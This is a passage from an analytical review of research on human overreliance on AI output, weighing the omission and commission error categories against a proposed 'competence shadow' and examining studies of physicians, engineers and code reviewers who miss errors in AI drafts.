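Ibrahim and colleagues provide much of the reasoning for keeping the two categories, although they write about overreliance in general and do not set out to defend the categories. They criticise older measures for assuming one decision at a time, because reliance on a text can vary by token (a word or part of one), sentence or topic. One such measure, agreement, is the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. Another, switch fraction, is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's.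 A third, weight of advice, suits numerical estimates and is how far a person moves towards the AI's figure, so someone who guesses 100, sees 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway.

None of these works well for an example from Ibrahim and colleagues, in which a user choosing between two options agrees with the model's argument for one but picks the other. Measuring agreement between the user's choice and the model's recommendation would show no reliance, yet the model has clearly influenced what the user thinks.

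Ibrahim and colleagues propose several replacements. Component-level acceptance records the user's response to each part of an answer, so it is the closest to statement-level scoring. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn a user's own draft into the final version, adjusted for length. They would also compare the meaning of sentences and paragraphs, track how much a user adopts over the turns of a conversation, and plant errors to see whether people check what they are told.

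Edit distance measures how much of a text changed, which can be a poor guide to whether the change was a mistake. Suppose the manager had read part of the contract, written down a notice period of 90 days, and changed it to 30 after reading the summary. That edit replaces one character but could be the most harmful in the document. Rewording the entire note in the summary's smoother style would produce a large edit distance, yet might introduce no error.

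The measures that compare texts also miss omitted content. The summary does not mention automatic renewal, so the manager can neither accept nor reject it, and leaving it out of the note requires no edits. This follows from how the field sees the problem, since Ibrahim and colleagues observe that researchers often describe overreliance as errors of commission.

Their proposal to judge outcomes comes closer to covering both errors. It defines overreliance as using a model and not achieving what you wanted, which researchers may not be able to determine for days or weeks. A manager stuck with an unwanted renewal would count as overrelying, and so might a manager whose project failed for some other reason. A manager who believed in the 30-day notice period but never needed to leave the contract would not count. Outcomes are therefore useful alongside part-by-part scoring, but they are a poor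 substitute for it.

### What silence tells a user

The comparison between missing content and a silent alarm also depends on what people conclude when an aid gives no prompt. Alberdi and colleagues studied this in breast cancer screening, where software marks suspicious areas on mammograms and a specialist decides whether to recall the patient for tests. The designers meant the marks only to draw attention to areas the specialist might overlook. Specialists who had already decided to recall a patient were not supposed to change their minds after seeing the software's output.

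In practice, the absence of a mark is informative. The software marks most cancers and many harmless areas too, so an unmarked area is less likely to contain cancer than an area about which the software has given no information. The size of the difference follows from Bayes' rule:

Odds of a problem when there is no prompt = odds beforehand × (1 − hit rate) ÷ (1 − false-prompt rate)

Suppose the software marks 90% of cancers and 30% of harmless areas. The odds of cancer in an unmarked area are then one-seventh (0.1 ÷ 0.7) of what they were before. A specialist with limited time has good reason to search such areas less carefully, and so will miss some of the cancers that the software misses. Alberdi and colleagues call this "normative reliance" because it fits a rational way of making decisions.

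They describe a second way that rational users can make the same error. A screening programme can handle only a limited number of recalls. If the software adds to that number, specialists may start to require stronger signs before they recall a patient whose mammogram the software has not marked. They may find more cancers overall and still miss a few that they would have caught without the software. Neither way requires complacency, and in the screening study the errors occurred even among users who said they mistrusted the software.

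Users can draw inferences from the aid's silence because it looks for one kind of thing, and they can learn from experience how often it fails. A summary's silence is harder to interpret. If it does not mention a limit on liability, the contract may contain no such limit, or the model may have treated the limit as minor or dropped it by mistake. The manager can't put a hit rate into the formula, because there is no agreed set of terms that the summary was supposed to report, and a slightly different request might have produced a different selection. A warning light also remains visible on the panel when it is off, whereas a manager who has never heard of automatic renewal sees nothing in the summary to suggest that a term is missing.

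Users may still treat the silence as informative. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves unsaid. If a manager asks a knowledgeable colleague for the main terms and hears nothing about renewal, the manager can reasonably assume that renewal is not a concern. Someone who makes the same assumption about a model's answer will behave much like the specialist looking at an unmarked area, but with far less justification.

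A study of clinicians suggests that people draw conclusions from the absence of an AI prediction even after being warned not to. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can cause this, alone or together, and each needs its own treatment. The AI was a predictive model that scored the likelihood of each condition and did not generate text.

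Each clinician assessed three patients without the AI and then six with it. One group saw every AI score. For the other group, the researchers replaced all the wrong scores and a few right ones with the message "the model defers to you". Clinicians in this group first had to confirm they understood that the AI might or might not have predicted the condition, and that they should make their own assessment. The results below are for the conditions on which the AI's score was either wrong or one of the few right scores hidden from the second group.

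| Treatment decisions | No AI | Scores shown | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient had the condition but went untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patient did not have the condition but received treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct decisions overall | 62% | 50% | 55% |

Hiding the scores removed the extra unnecessary treatment but did not reduce the extra missed treatment. A clinician who fails to treat pneumonia when the AI's pneumonia score is hidden makes something very close to an omission error. The evidence was in the case notes, and the cases without AI show how often clinicians miss it anyway. These missed treatments are the best support in these experiments for applying the omission category to AI. However, patients went untreated about as often when a wrong score was shown as when the score was hidden, so the distinction between commission and omission made no visible difference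 to them.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the AI had found nothing, or that the displayed scores drew attention to the other conditions. Missed treatment rose 13 points among clinicians who had not used such tools before and 2 points among those who had, although the two groups also differed in age and profession. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could also have contributed. The response form listed all three conditions, so no clinician had to think of pneumonia without help, whereas the manager in the contract example has to think of renewal.

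### Models that check work

Defenders of the two categories can reply that summarising is only one use of a language model. Programmers also ask models to review code, which is much more like using an alarm. The code exists before the review, the programmer can read it, and the comments refer to particular lines. Alberdi and colleagues describe a spell-checker in similar terms, with the document as the raw data, a misspelled word as the thing to detect, and the highlight as the prompt to the user. A programmer who approves a faulty line because the review did not flag it makes an omission error in the original sense, and one who changes a correct line because the review wrongly flagged it makes a commission error.

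This is a good reply for narrow requests. Users know that a spell-checker looks for words that are not in its dictionary. But a request to review some code could cover security, speed, readability or whether the program does what the customer asked for, and if the model makes no comments, the programmer can't tell which of these it examined. The programmer can specify what to check by asking about particular kinds of flaw.

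Users can go further and ask the model to report on every item, including those where it found nothing. A gap then becomes a statement such as "no injection flaws found", and wrongly believing it is a commission error, as with the contract model that answers that there is no related clause. This might be worth doing, since Skitka's training helped only with commission errors. But that is a guess based on one experiment with students, and Jabbour and colleagues found that a wrong score was no better than a hidden one at preventing missed treatment.

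Using AI to check work also brings back an error that is neither omission nor commission. Alberdi and colleagues describe mammograms on which a correct mark sits among many obviously false ones. The specialist may conclude that the marks mean little and dismiss the correct one. A programmer who receives thirty trivial comments and skips the serious one makes the same mistake. The aid flagged the problem, so this is not an omission error, and the programmer accepted nothing false, so it is not a commission error. Parasuraman and Riley call ignoring automated warnings "disuse". The example does not refute Skitka's categories, which cover only people who defer too much, but a study that counted only those two errors would miss some of the harm that a noisy reviewer causes.

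Whether a model acts as an alarm therefore depends partly on when the person sees the work. A manager who reads the contract and then asks the model what they have overlooked is using it much as a specialist uses the screening software. Requiring users to record a provisional decision before they see any prompts could enforce that order. Alberdi and colleagues consider this remedy and warn that the extra step could make matters worse if it adds to the time pressure, because people in a hurry also search less.

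## The case for a third category

The argument for a third category is that a model's answer can harm someone's work by shaping what they think of, even if it contains no errors for them to accept. Recording a provisional decision before seeing the output could therefore be worthwhile even if the model were always correct.

Suppose the summary of the supplier's contract has no faults, covers all twelve terms correctly and puts the expiry of the price cap next to the cap. The manager checks each term against the contract and prepares to negotiate over the price and the notice period. A manager who had started from a blank page might also have asked what happens to the company's customer data when the contract ends. The contract has no clause about this, so the summary doesn't mention it. The manager accepted nothing false, so this isn't a commission error. "Omission error" fits poorly too,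 because the summary left out none of the contract's terms. The manager may still sign a worse contract than an unaided manager would have.

A third category is worth adding only if it covers cases that the omission and commission categories cannot describe, and if those cases have a different cause and need a different remedy. The difference in remedy matters most in practice, as Skitka's training results showed for omission and commission errors.

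### The competence shadow

The fullest statement of this view is about safety engineering, where engineers list the ways a machine could hurt people before anyone uses it. Some teams now let a language model write the first draft of this list. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that such a draft narrows the thinking of the engineer who reviews it, and that the danger lies in "what it prevents from being considered". The paper's main example is a robot that looks after elderly people at home.

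Siddique describes four mechanisms. In the first, scope framing, the AI's list defines what counts as a hazard. A model trained mostly on general robotics literature might organise its list around mechanical failures and collisions. An engineer working from that list will easily think of another collision, but may not think of a resident with dementia who doesn't understand the robot's warning signal.

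Reviewers also have to divide their time between checking what is on the list and searching for what is not. Checking has a clear end and visible progress, while an hour of searching may produce nothing. Siddique estimates that engineers spend 60% to 70% of their effort on checking. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), a study of tools that highlight doubtful parts of AI-written code, similarly reports that participants often dealt with the highlighted errors but submitted the code without fixing what was missing, which the tools could not highlight. Showing that the highlights caused this oversight would require evidence that people miss such gaps more often with highlights than without them.

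The third mechanism is doubt about findings missing from the AI's list. Engineers who think of a hazard that the list omits may drop it, reasoning that a system with access to so many safety analyses would have included it. They keep hazards that are also on the list because the match reassures them.

The last mechanism is organisational. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes have a reason to shorten the schedule. Reviewers with less time search less, but the finished document doesn't show it, so managers may shorten the schedule again.

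### Working through the arithmetic

Siddique measures quality as the share of all hazards that someone identifies. In the main example, an engineer working alone finds 85% of them and the AI finds 65%. The engineer then reviews the AI's list, keeps every real hazard on it, and searches for the 35% that it lacks:

Share identified = 0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.68

The three numbers in brackets stand for framing, attention and doubt, and their product is 0.168. The 0.6 stands for a 40% cut in time. Adding the mechanisms one by one gives the following results.

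| Mechanism added | Multiplier | Hazards identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 94.8% |
| Scope framing | 0.8 | 88.8% |
| Attention spent on checking | 0.3 | 72.1% |
| Doubt about findings the AI lacks | 0.7 | 70.0% |
| Compressed time | 0.6 | 68.0% |

Cutting time seems to have little effect only because it comes last, when hardly any searching is left to lose. On its own, the same cut would lower the result from 94.8% to 82.9%.

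Of 100 hazards, the AI lists 65. An engineer working alone would have found about 30 of the other 35, but an engineer reviewing the AI's draft finds 3. The draft also includes about 10 hazards that the engineer would have missed, so the engineer ends up with about 17 fewer hazards than without AI.

Siddique chose these illustrative parameters to represent a moderate effect and states that nobody has measured them in safety engineering, so the 68% is not a finding about engineers. The break-even point can be tested, however. With these starting figures, the draft does no net harm if reviewers keep at least 67% of their unaided ability to find what the AI missed. The illustrative multipliers leave them with 10%, so the multipliers could be far too pessimistic and the draft would still do net harm.

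The attention multiplier is probably too pessimistic. Under it, an engineer who spends 30% of the time searching would find 30% as much. People usually find the obvious things first, so they may find much more than that in a short search.

The model also favors AI by leaving out false content. One study that Siddique cites found that experts had to correct about half of the dangerous control actions that ChatGPT proposed. A real reviewer would have to catch such errors as well as the gaps.

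Siddique also miscalculates how good the AI must be for reviewing its draft to match working alone. The stated threshold is 74% of hazards, but the formula gives about 84%. If the AI identified 74%, an engineer reviewing its draft would identify only 76%, compared with 85% working alone.

Siddique cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants as evidence that the way people work with AI can make them perform worse. AI help lowered the consultants' performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. But consultants who accept a poor answer to such a task are making commission errors. The experiment doesn't show that a sound but incomplete answer narrows people's thinking.

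### Omission errors under another name

The main objection to treating the shadow as a new category is that Siddique defines quality as the share of hazards identified, so every loss of quality is a hazard that nobody identified. In the example, the AI also missed all 32 of those hazards, so they look like ordinary omission errors. The reviewing engineer overlooks about 91% of the hazards absent from the list, while the engineer working alone would overlook 15% of them. Skitka compared aided and unaided students in the same way and found a similar result. Siddique describes the four mechanisms as consistent with automation bias and does not present the shadow as a third type of user error.

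A defender of the third category can reply that the cause is different, because it lies in what the AI did say. Siddique argues that safety standards treat an AI tool's output as either correct or incorrect, and so overlook the most dangerous case, output that looks correct. A list can be plausible and accurate in every line and still make it harder for the reviewer to see what is missing. Unlike an alarm that stays silent, a page of collision hazards gives the reader new ideas about where to look, and they may be the wrong ones.

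This reply has some force, but the contrast with older aids is weaker than it seems. Skitka's students probably stopped scanning the gauges because the aid had prompted them correctly on most events, so its output contributed to their omission errors too. The difference is that reliable prompts free an operator for other tasks, while a list of hazards keeps the reviewer's attention on the list.

An experiment could show how much this matters. Engineers would all analyse the same robot, some with one of several AI drafts and a control group with none. Every draft would leave out the same ten hazards, but the drafts would differ in what they included. One might concentrate on collisions and another on the residents' behaviour. If the number of missed hazards depended on the content of the draft, that content would be the cause. If every draft had the same effect, the ordinary explanation for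 omission errors would be enough. Siddique calls for controlled studies that compare ways of working with AI. Those studies would measure the size of the shadow, but they would not separate these explanations unless they also varied the drafts.

The closest thing to such evidence so far is the increase in missed treatment that Jabbour and colleagues found when they hid the AI's score. This would be scope framing if the other displayed scores drew the clinicians' attention away, but the clinicians may instead have read the missing score as a negative result.

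A different problem with the old definition arises when people doubt a finding because the AI lacks it. If an engineer thinks of a hazard but drops it because it isn't on the AI's list, Skitka's wording does not strictly apply, since the engineer did notice the hazard. A small extension would cover failing to act on a problem as well as failing to notice it. Jovchevski and colleagues call the engineer's kind of thinking strong automation bias.

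### Does the shadow need its own remedy?

Siddique recommends changing the order of work and compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Hazards identified |
|---|---|
| AI drafts the list and an engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Engineer does the analysis and AI only formats and cross-references | 84% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| Engineer does the analysis first, then AI looks for gaps | 90% |

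The 88% and 68% figures are not comparable, because the first assumes three engineers and the second assumes one. With three engineers, the draft-first arrangement would reach 73%. With one, the formula for separate work gives 84%, less than the 85% the engineer finds alone, which is impossible if the two lists are simply combined. This happens because that formula, unlike the others, subtracts 12 points for blind spots that people and AI share.

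A more serious problem with the 90% is that the formula leaves out time pressure, which by Siddique's own definition also affects the engineer's initial analysis. If managers cut the engineer's time by the same 40%, the result falls to about 67%, slightly below the figure for reviewing an AI draft. Going first protects the engineer's thinking only if there is enough time to do it. Without any cut in time, the result is 90% when the engineer goes first and 70% when the engineer reviews an AI draft, so the order still matters a great deal in the model.

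However, Alberdi and colleagues had already considered having the person go first, for mammogram software, in 2009. *Trusting the Tool* lists this remedy among "cognitive forcing functions", procedures that make people think before they see an AI's recommendation, and notes that they reduce overreliance in general. The same advice would therefore apply even if the shadow had no name of its own.

The usual advice to check AI output carefully could make matters worse, because checking leaves less time to search for omissions. This is a good reason to warn reviewers about the shadow, but it mainly confirms that commission and omission errors need different treatment. Working without the aid first is easier with written work because of the nature of the task. An engineer can write a list before reading the AI's, but a pilot cannot monitor the engines for a whole flight and then switch on the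 aid.

### Lowered standards

Working first would not help someone whose own judgement had already changed. *The Supervision Paradox* (Naito, 2026) argues that regular use of AI has this effect. Someone monitoring a machine can compare its temperature with a fixed safe range, but someone reviewing text has to rely largely on their own sense of what good text looks like. AI-generated text is more regular than human writing, and reviewers who read a lot of it gradually come to treat that regularity as normal. A subtle distortion in a familiar format then no longer feels odd, even to an attentive reviewer. Naito suggests that such reviewers may become better at choosing among the options an AI presents and worse at noticing a risk outside them.

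Hiroki Naito, the paper's only author, works for UTIE Instruments, a Japanese company that also funded the paper. The paper contains no data of its own and presents its conclusions as conditional on its assumptions. Much of the research it cites shows that people accept wrong AI output or that writing with AI reduces variety in vocabulary. Naito also cites the error rates that Asgari and colleagues found in AI-written clinical notes as evidence that errors become routine. Those rates measure the model's errors, which are known because doctors found them. None of this research follows the same reviewers over time to see whether they catch fewer errors.

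Naito also argues that AI could increase the number of errors by increasing volume, even if it lowers the error rate. In Naito's example, a drug regulator wrongly approves 0.1% of 1,000 applications a year, or one harmful drug. If AI cut the error rate to 0.01% but raised the number of applications to 100,000, the regulator would approve ten harmful drugs a year. This would happen whether or not reviewers' standards changed, and each wrong approval based on the AI's output would be an ordinary commission error.

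Two large studies have followed people's judgements of AI work over time, and their results differ. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They made 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also made fewer comments on particular lines of code, from an average of 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

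The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely, so the drop in comments suggests habit. But an equally careful reviewer would also leave fewer comments if the code had fewer faults.

They also found that approval was related to a reviewer's experience and hardly at all to the date, which is evidence against a general improvement in the code. Still, half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, and each reviewer gained experience as time passed, so the two are hard to separate.

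Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found the opposite trend on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, call a tie, or mark both as bad. The study covers 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that people judged often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote.

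Arena voters chose to compare models, and they saw two answers side by side. A tired reviewer with one answer and a deadline may behave differently. The votes also don't show whether people had higher standards or were reading more closely. But they count against the simple claim that contact with AI makes people easier to please.

The two findings may still be compatible. Chen and colleagues think that people judge an answer against the AI they are used to, so older models look worse as new ones improve. Naito also expects standards to follow exposure. Someone could therefore learn to reject a clumsy answer from an old model and also stop noticing the faults that current models share. To find out, researchers would have to give the same reviewers answers with planted errors at intervals over several months. Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws.

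If reviewers' standards do fall, that would be another cause of the two existing types of error, much like divided attention, rather than a third type. A reviewer with lower standards would accept more false statements and overlook more missing content. Naito proposes limiting how many cases a person can approve each day, banning batch approval, and regularly changing reviewers' tasks to reset their sense of what is normal. The limits make sense for any tired or hurried reviewer. Only the change of task is aimed specifically at lowered standards, and it might not work if the new task involves reading more text from the same model.

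### Other proposed names

Few other authors propose a further category, and most who do mean something different. Kim, Yu and Yi (2026), in *The LLM Fallacy*, describe people who take work they produced with a language model as proof of their own ability. Someone who writes fluent emails in a foreign language with a model's help may come to believe that they know the language well. Kim and colleagues distinguish this from automation bias because it can happen when the model's output is entirely correct. The mistake is about the person's own ability, though, and doesn't make the emails worse. The paper defines the idea and gives examples but doesn't test it with an experiment.

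Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, propose a "hermeneutic" error, an error of interpretation that a plausible answer and its reader create together. Three evaluators rated answers from four chatbots in three rounds, and two analysts then examined the ratings. In the last round, the researchers asked the chatbots about things that did not exist, such as a UNESCO charter on AI education. Google's Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter but then listed the changes UNESCO had made in the field. None of the evaluators objected to this speculation. Believing it without checking would be a commission error under the older definitions. Oliveira and colleagues also report that the evaluators' judgement drifted between rounds, but the questions and scoring forms changed each time, so exposure to AI may not have caused the drift.

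Other proposals concern people's abilities. Naito cites McCormick's term "interpretive debt" for the way long conversations with a capable AI can reorganise someone's judgement even if the AI makes no mistakes. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Cognitive Coherence and Cognitive Debt* (2026) describes the main risk of AI in academic publishing as a gradual loss of the abilities that scholarship depends on. One of its examples is whether to read a manuscript before or after its AI summary. Siddique raises the same question about order in a different profession. Misleading emphasis and the gradual degradation of documents that models edit are stronger candidates for a third category, because researchers can study both in the work itself.

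Most authors keep the original two categories. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) applies them even to AI agents that use other software. The agent answers a question about a medical image, receives a false finding from a tool, and answers again. If it gives up a correct answer, this counts as a commission error. The two categories fit this design well because the agent commits to an answer at the start and gives one answer at the end. The design could not detect a shadow, because the question is fixed in advance and the agent doesn't have to think of anything new.

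### Harm without a list of what is missing

The faultless contract summary is harder for defenders of the two categories to classify than Siddique's hazards. In the safety example, a complete set of hazards exists, at least in principle, and the AI should have listed each one it missed. In the contract example, the model did everything the manager asked. The data question counts as missing content only if the summary should have included whatever would have helped the manager. The omission category would then cover every useful thought that an answer did not prompt, and no scorer could list them all.

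Research on peer review suggests that people who consider only the problems an AI lists could miss many that they would have found themselves. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of statistical analyses and found that they mostly identified different problems. The AI reviewers caught serious bugs in the code that the human reviewers missed. They could check whether a calculation was correct, but not whether its interpretation made scientific sense. The people and the models worked separately, however, so the study doesn't show whether reviewers who start from an AI's list miss what they would otherwise have found.

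*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. Replacing one person on a panel with an AI hardly reduced the panel's variety. Variety would probably fall more if everyone on the panel started from an AI review, since they would be likely to share a starting point, but the study did not test this.

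A similar loss of variety is possible in creative work. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) examined nine people who built software by describing what they wanted to an AI. Of their 440 spoken judgements of its output, 185 concerned whether it worked, 154 how it looked, and only 15 (3.4%) its originality. In 14 of 54 rounds, they gave no spoken verdict and left the output as it was. If the AI's default designs resemble one another, this kind of checking will not catch it.

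It is debatable whether anyone in that study made an error. Each person may have ended up with a better product than they could have built alone, and originality may not have mattered to them. The loss falls on the group, which gets nine similar products. Omission and commission errors are mistakes by one person, so neither category covers this loss, and a third category of user error wouldn't either.

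With a comparison group, researchers could study the effect on individual users without a list. They would give some managers the contract alone and others the contract with a faultless summary, then compare the questions each group raised in the negotiation. If the managers with the summary raised fewer useful questions about matters it did not cover, that loss would not clearly count as either an omission or a commission error.

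## Do people catch a wrong statement among correct ones?

Scoring each statement in an answer separately is useful only if people keep some parts of the answer and change others. Otherwise, one score per answer would be enough. Drafts that people edit before use are a good test of this, because the edits show which parts they accepted.

### Doctors editing AI drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written reply that they could edit before sending. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the serious faults in four of the replies. One reply misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed the urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication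 of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each fault. The average miss rate was 66.6%, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one physician corrected all four. (Medical Economics reports that five physicians caught the ketoacidosis, which would put the average at 67.5% or higher, so one of these figures is slightly off.)

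Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty replies without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each fault, at least 20% must have edited the reply but left the fault in. Whole-answer scoring could count these physicians as having rejected the draft, along with the participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment who asked for changes to the wrong paragraph. People in both experiments treated the parts of an answer separately, as statement-level scoring assumes, but many changed, or asked for changes to, a part that wasn't the problem.

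The simulation had no group of physicians who replied without drafts, so it doesn't show how many would have missed the two emergencies anyway. Probably few would have missed the ketoacidosis, since the child had textbook signs of it.

Emergency physicians in Seoul did much better, though on a single false item. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, had six of them write discharge notes for the same 50 cases twice, first by hand and then, after an hour's break, by editing AI drafts. An audit of the drafts found one invented item, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. They had already written their own note on the same patient, the order Siddique recommends. However, raters who did not know which note was which scored the edited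 notes slightly below the untouched drafts for correctness (4.38 against 4.45 out of 5) and completeness (4.23 against 4.34).

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. Ten residents, doctors still in specialist training, edited two versions of the "hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during the patient's stay, for each of 100 admissions. The patient's own doctors had written one version, and a tool running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the other. Residents had ten minutes with the patient's record and three minutes to improve each version, and they did not know which version the tool had written.

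On average, the residents edited 31.5% of the AI version and 44.8% of the doctors' version. Eight attending physicians (senior doctors) then compared the edited pairs, also without knowing the source. They judged that the doctors' version had less false content in 52 of 200 comparisons, though the difference was only slight in 43 of those. They judged that the AI version had less in 19, and the other 129 were ties.

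Small and colleagues attribute the lighter editing to better AI drafts. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, Small also warns that an AI draft can convince clinicians that it is correct. Both explanations may be partly right. Nobody counted the false statements before the residents started, so the share they caught is unknown. They may have caught the same share in both versions but had more errors to catch in the AI version.

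If they were less critical of the AI drafts, trust in computers was probably not the reason, because they didn't know which drafts were written by AI, though they may have guessed, since the AI drafts varied much less in length. Tidy, complete-looking prose could have made them less careful, whoever wrote it. The tool also worked from summaries of summaries, which often scrambled the order of events. Newer models may not have this weakness.

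### False content and missing content

In Biro's simulation, two of the faulty replies contained false content, one about a drug name and one about vaccination, and the other two failed to flag an emergency. Five physicians caught the missed ketoacidosis, and at most seven caught any other fault, so omissions were at most slightly harder to notice than false statements.

Medical Economics calls the fault in the ketoacidosis reply an omission, but the reply also gave the parent a false explanation. A physician who sent it made an omission error by overlooking the emergency and a commission error by passing on the wrong diagnosis. A study that counts faulty drafts would record these two errors as one miss.

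At NYU Langone, attending physicians rated the AI versions as more complete than the doctors' versions but worse on false content. On a scale from −10 to 10, where positive numbers favour the AI version, the average was 3.00 for completeness and −0.98 for freedom from false content. The residents' vigilance probably explains little of the gain in completeness, since they added an average of 197 characters to an AI version and 359 to a doctors' version. The AI versions were more complete mainly because the drafts already covered the patient's arrival, treatment and discharge.

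The Seoul study came close to measuring omission errors properly. The audit found six items missing from the 50 AI drafts. Song and colleagues looked for each item in the notes that the six physicians had written by hand, and 21 of the 36 notes also lacked it. They conclude that the items were not very important. But the other 15 handwritten notes included the item. If the same physicians then left it out when they edited the AI draft, those would be omission errors, and each physician's own earlier note would be the control. Song and colleagues checked the edited notes for the invented splint but looked for the missing items only in the handwritten notes.

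People's ordinary checking habits probably catch false content more readily than missing content. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI for clinical documents at least weekly. These users said they checked an average of 70% of outputs line by line, and those who trusted the tools more checked less. Thirty-six of the 56 had come across an error that could have affected a patient. The checking figures are self-reported and probably too high. Even if the 70% is accurate, we can infer little from it about whether users notice missing content, which line-by-line checking can't find.

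### When people must judge every answer

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 members of the public check details that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each article came with five answers, such as the study's location and main finding, and participants had to mark every answer correct or incorrect. The researchers had replaced about 30% of the answers with plausible false versions.

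One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third read an AI's explanation of the answer. Irons and colleagues report how often each group accepted an answer and how often its verdicts were right. Correct answers that people accepted count towards both figures, so subtracting one from the other isolates the wrong answers:

Share of wrong answers caught = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

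For the group with the article, that is (0.857 − 0.715 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or 74%.

| What participants could consult | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Seconds per correct judgement | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 74% | 45.8 | 2.0 |
| Three matching paragraphs | 84% | 81% | 33.0 | 1.9 |
| AI explanation | 98% | 41% | 25.4 | 1.8 |

People who had the article or its paragraphs caught far more of the errors than Biro's physicians, who caught about a third. Having to judge each answer may have helped. The task may also have helped, since it is easier to see that a study took place in Scotland than to recognise an emergency in a parent's message.

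The groups' overall accuracy was 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Overall accuracy obscures a large drop in error detection because most answers were right, so a group that accepted nearly all of them still scored well.

The last column of the table uses a measure from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell right from wrong from the general willingness to accept:

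Discrimination = z(correct answers accepted) − z(wrong answers accepted)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A person who accepts right and wrong answers equally often scores 0, and one who accepts 84% of the right answers and 16% of the wrong ones scores about 2. These scores are rough because they come from group averages. They suggest that the explanations mostly made people more likely to accept any answer, and barely changed how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones. People still accepted 59% of the wrong answers, so those errors would reach anyone relying on their checks.

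The explanations gave participants an especially strong reason to accept the answers. The model was prompted to justify each answer, including the false ones, but participants were told that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was right. Ordinary explanations might mislead people less.

Radiologists who were looking only for errors did better still. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues with 200 radiology reports containing planted errors, including omissions, insertions and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and attending physicians and residents caught 80.0%. Someone editing a draft to send it has a different goal, which may explain much of the gap between these results and Biro's.

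### Do correct surroundings hide a false statement?

Correct material could make a false statement harder to notice in two ways. True statements in the same answer might make it seem more credible, and a long run of correct answers might make the reader less watchful.

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 professionals 15 answers by GPT-5 to questions from a critical-thinking test and asked whether each answer was correct. In seven of the answers, the researchers had changed the yes-or-no conclusion but left the reasoning above it intact. For example, one question asked whether a statement about free speech today depends on an assumption about its history. The reasoning in GPT-5's answer was that it doesn't, so a faulty version would keep that reasoning but conclude that it does. Participants could catch such an error without an outside source,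 because the correct reasoning was on the same screen.

| Length of answer | Accepted when correct | Accepted when the conclusion was wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 71.5% | 75.5% | −0.1 |
| Medium | 81.1% | 45.8% | 1.0 |
| Long | 79.5% | 69.3% | 0.3 |

With short answers, people accepted the wrong ones slightly more often than the right ones, so they effectively could not tell them apart. They did best with answers of medium length. Friedman and colleagues think moderate explanation may help people think critically, but the evidence for that is weak. Each question came with only one answer, so answers of different lengths were also answers to different questions. There were only seven faulty answers, so the result could depend on one or two hard ones. The longest answer was 150 words, much shorter than many that chatbots write.

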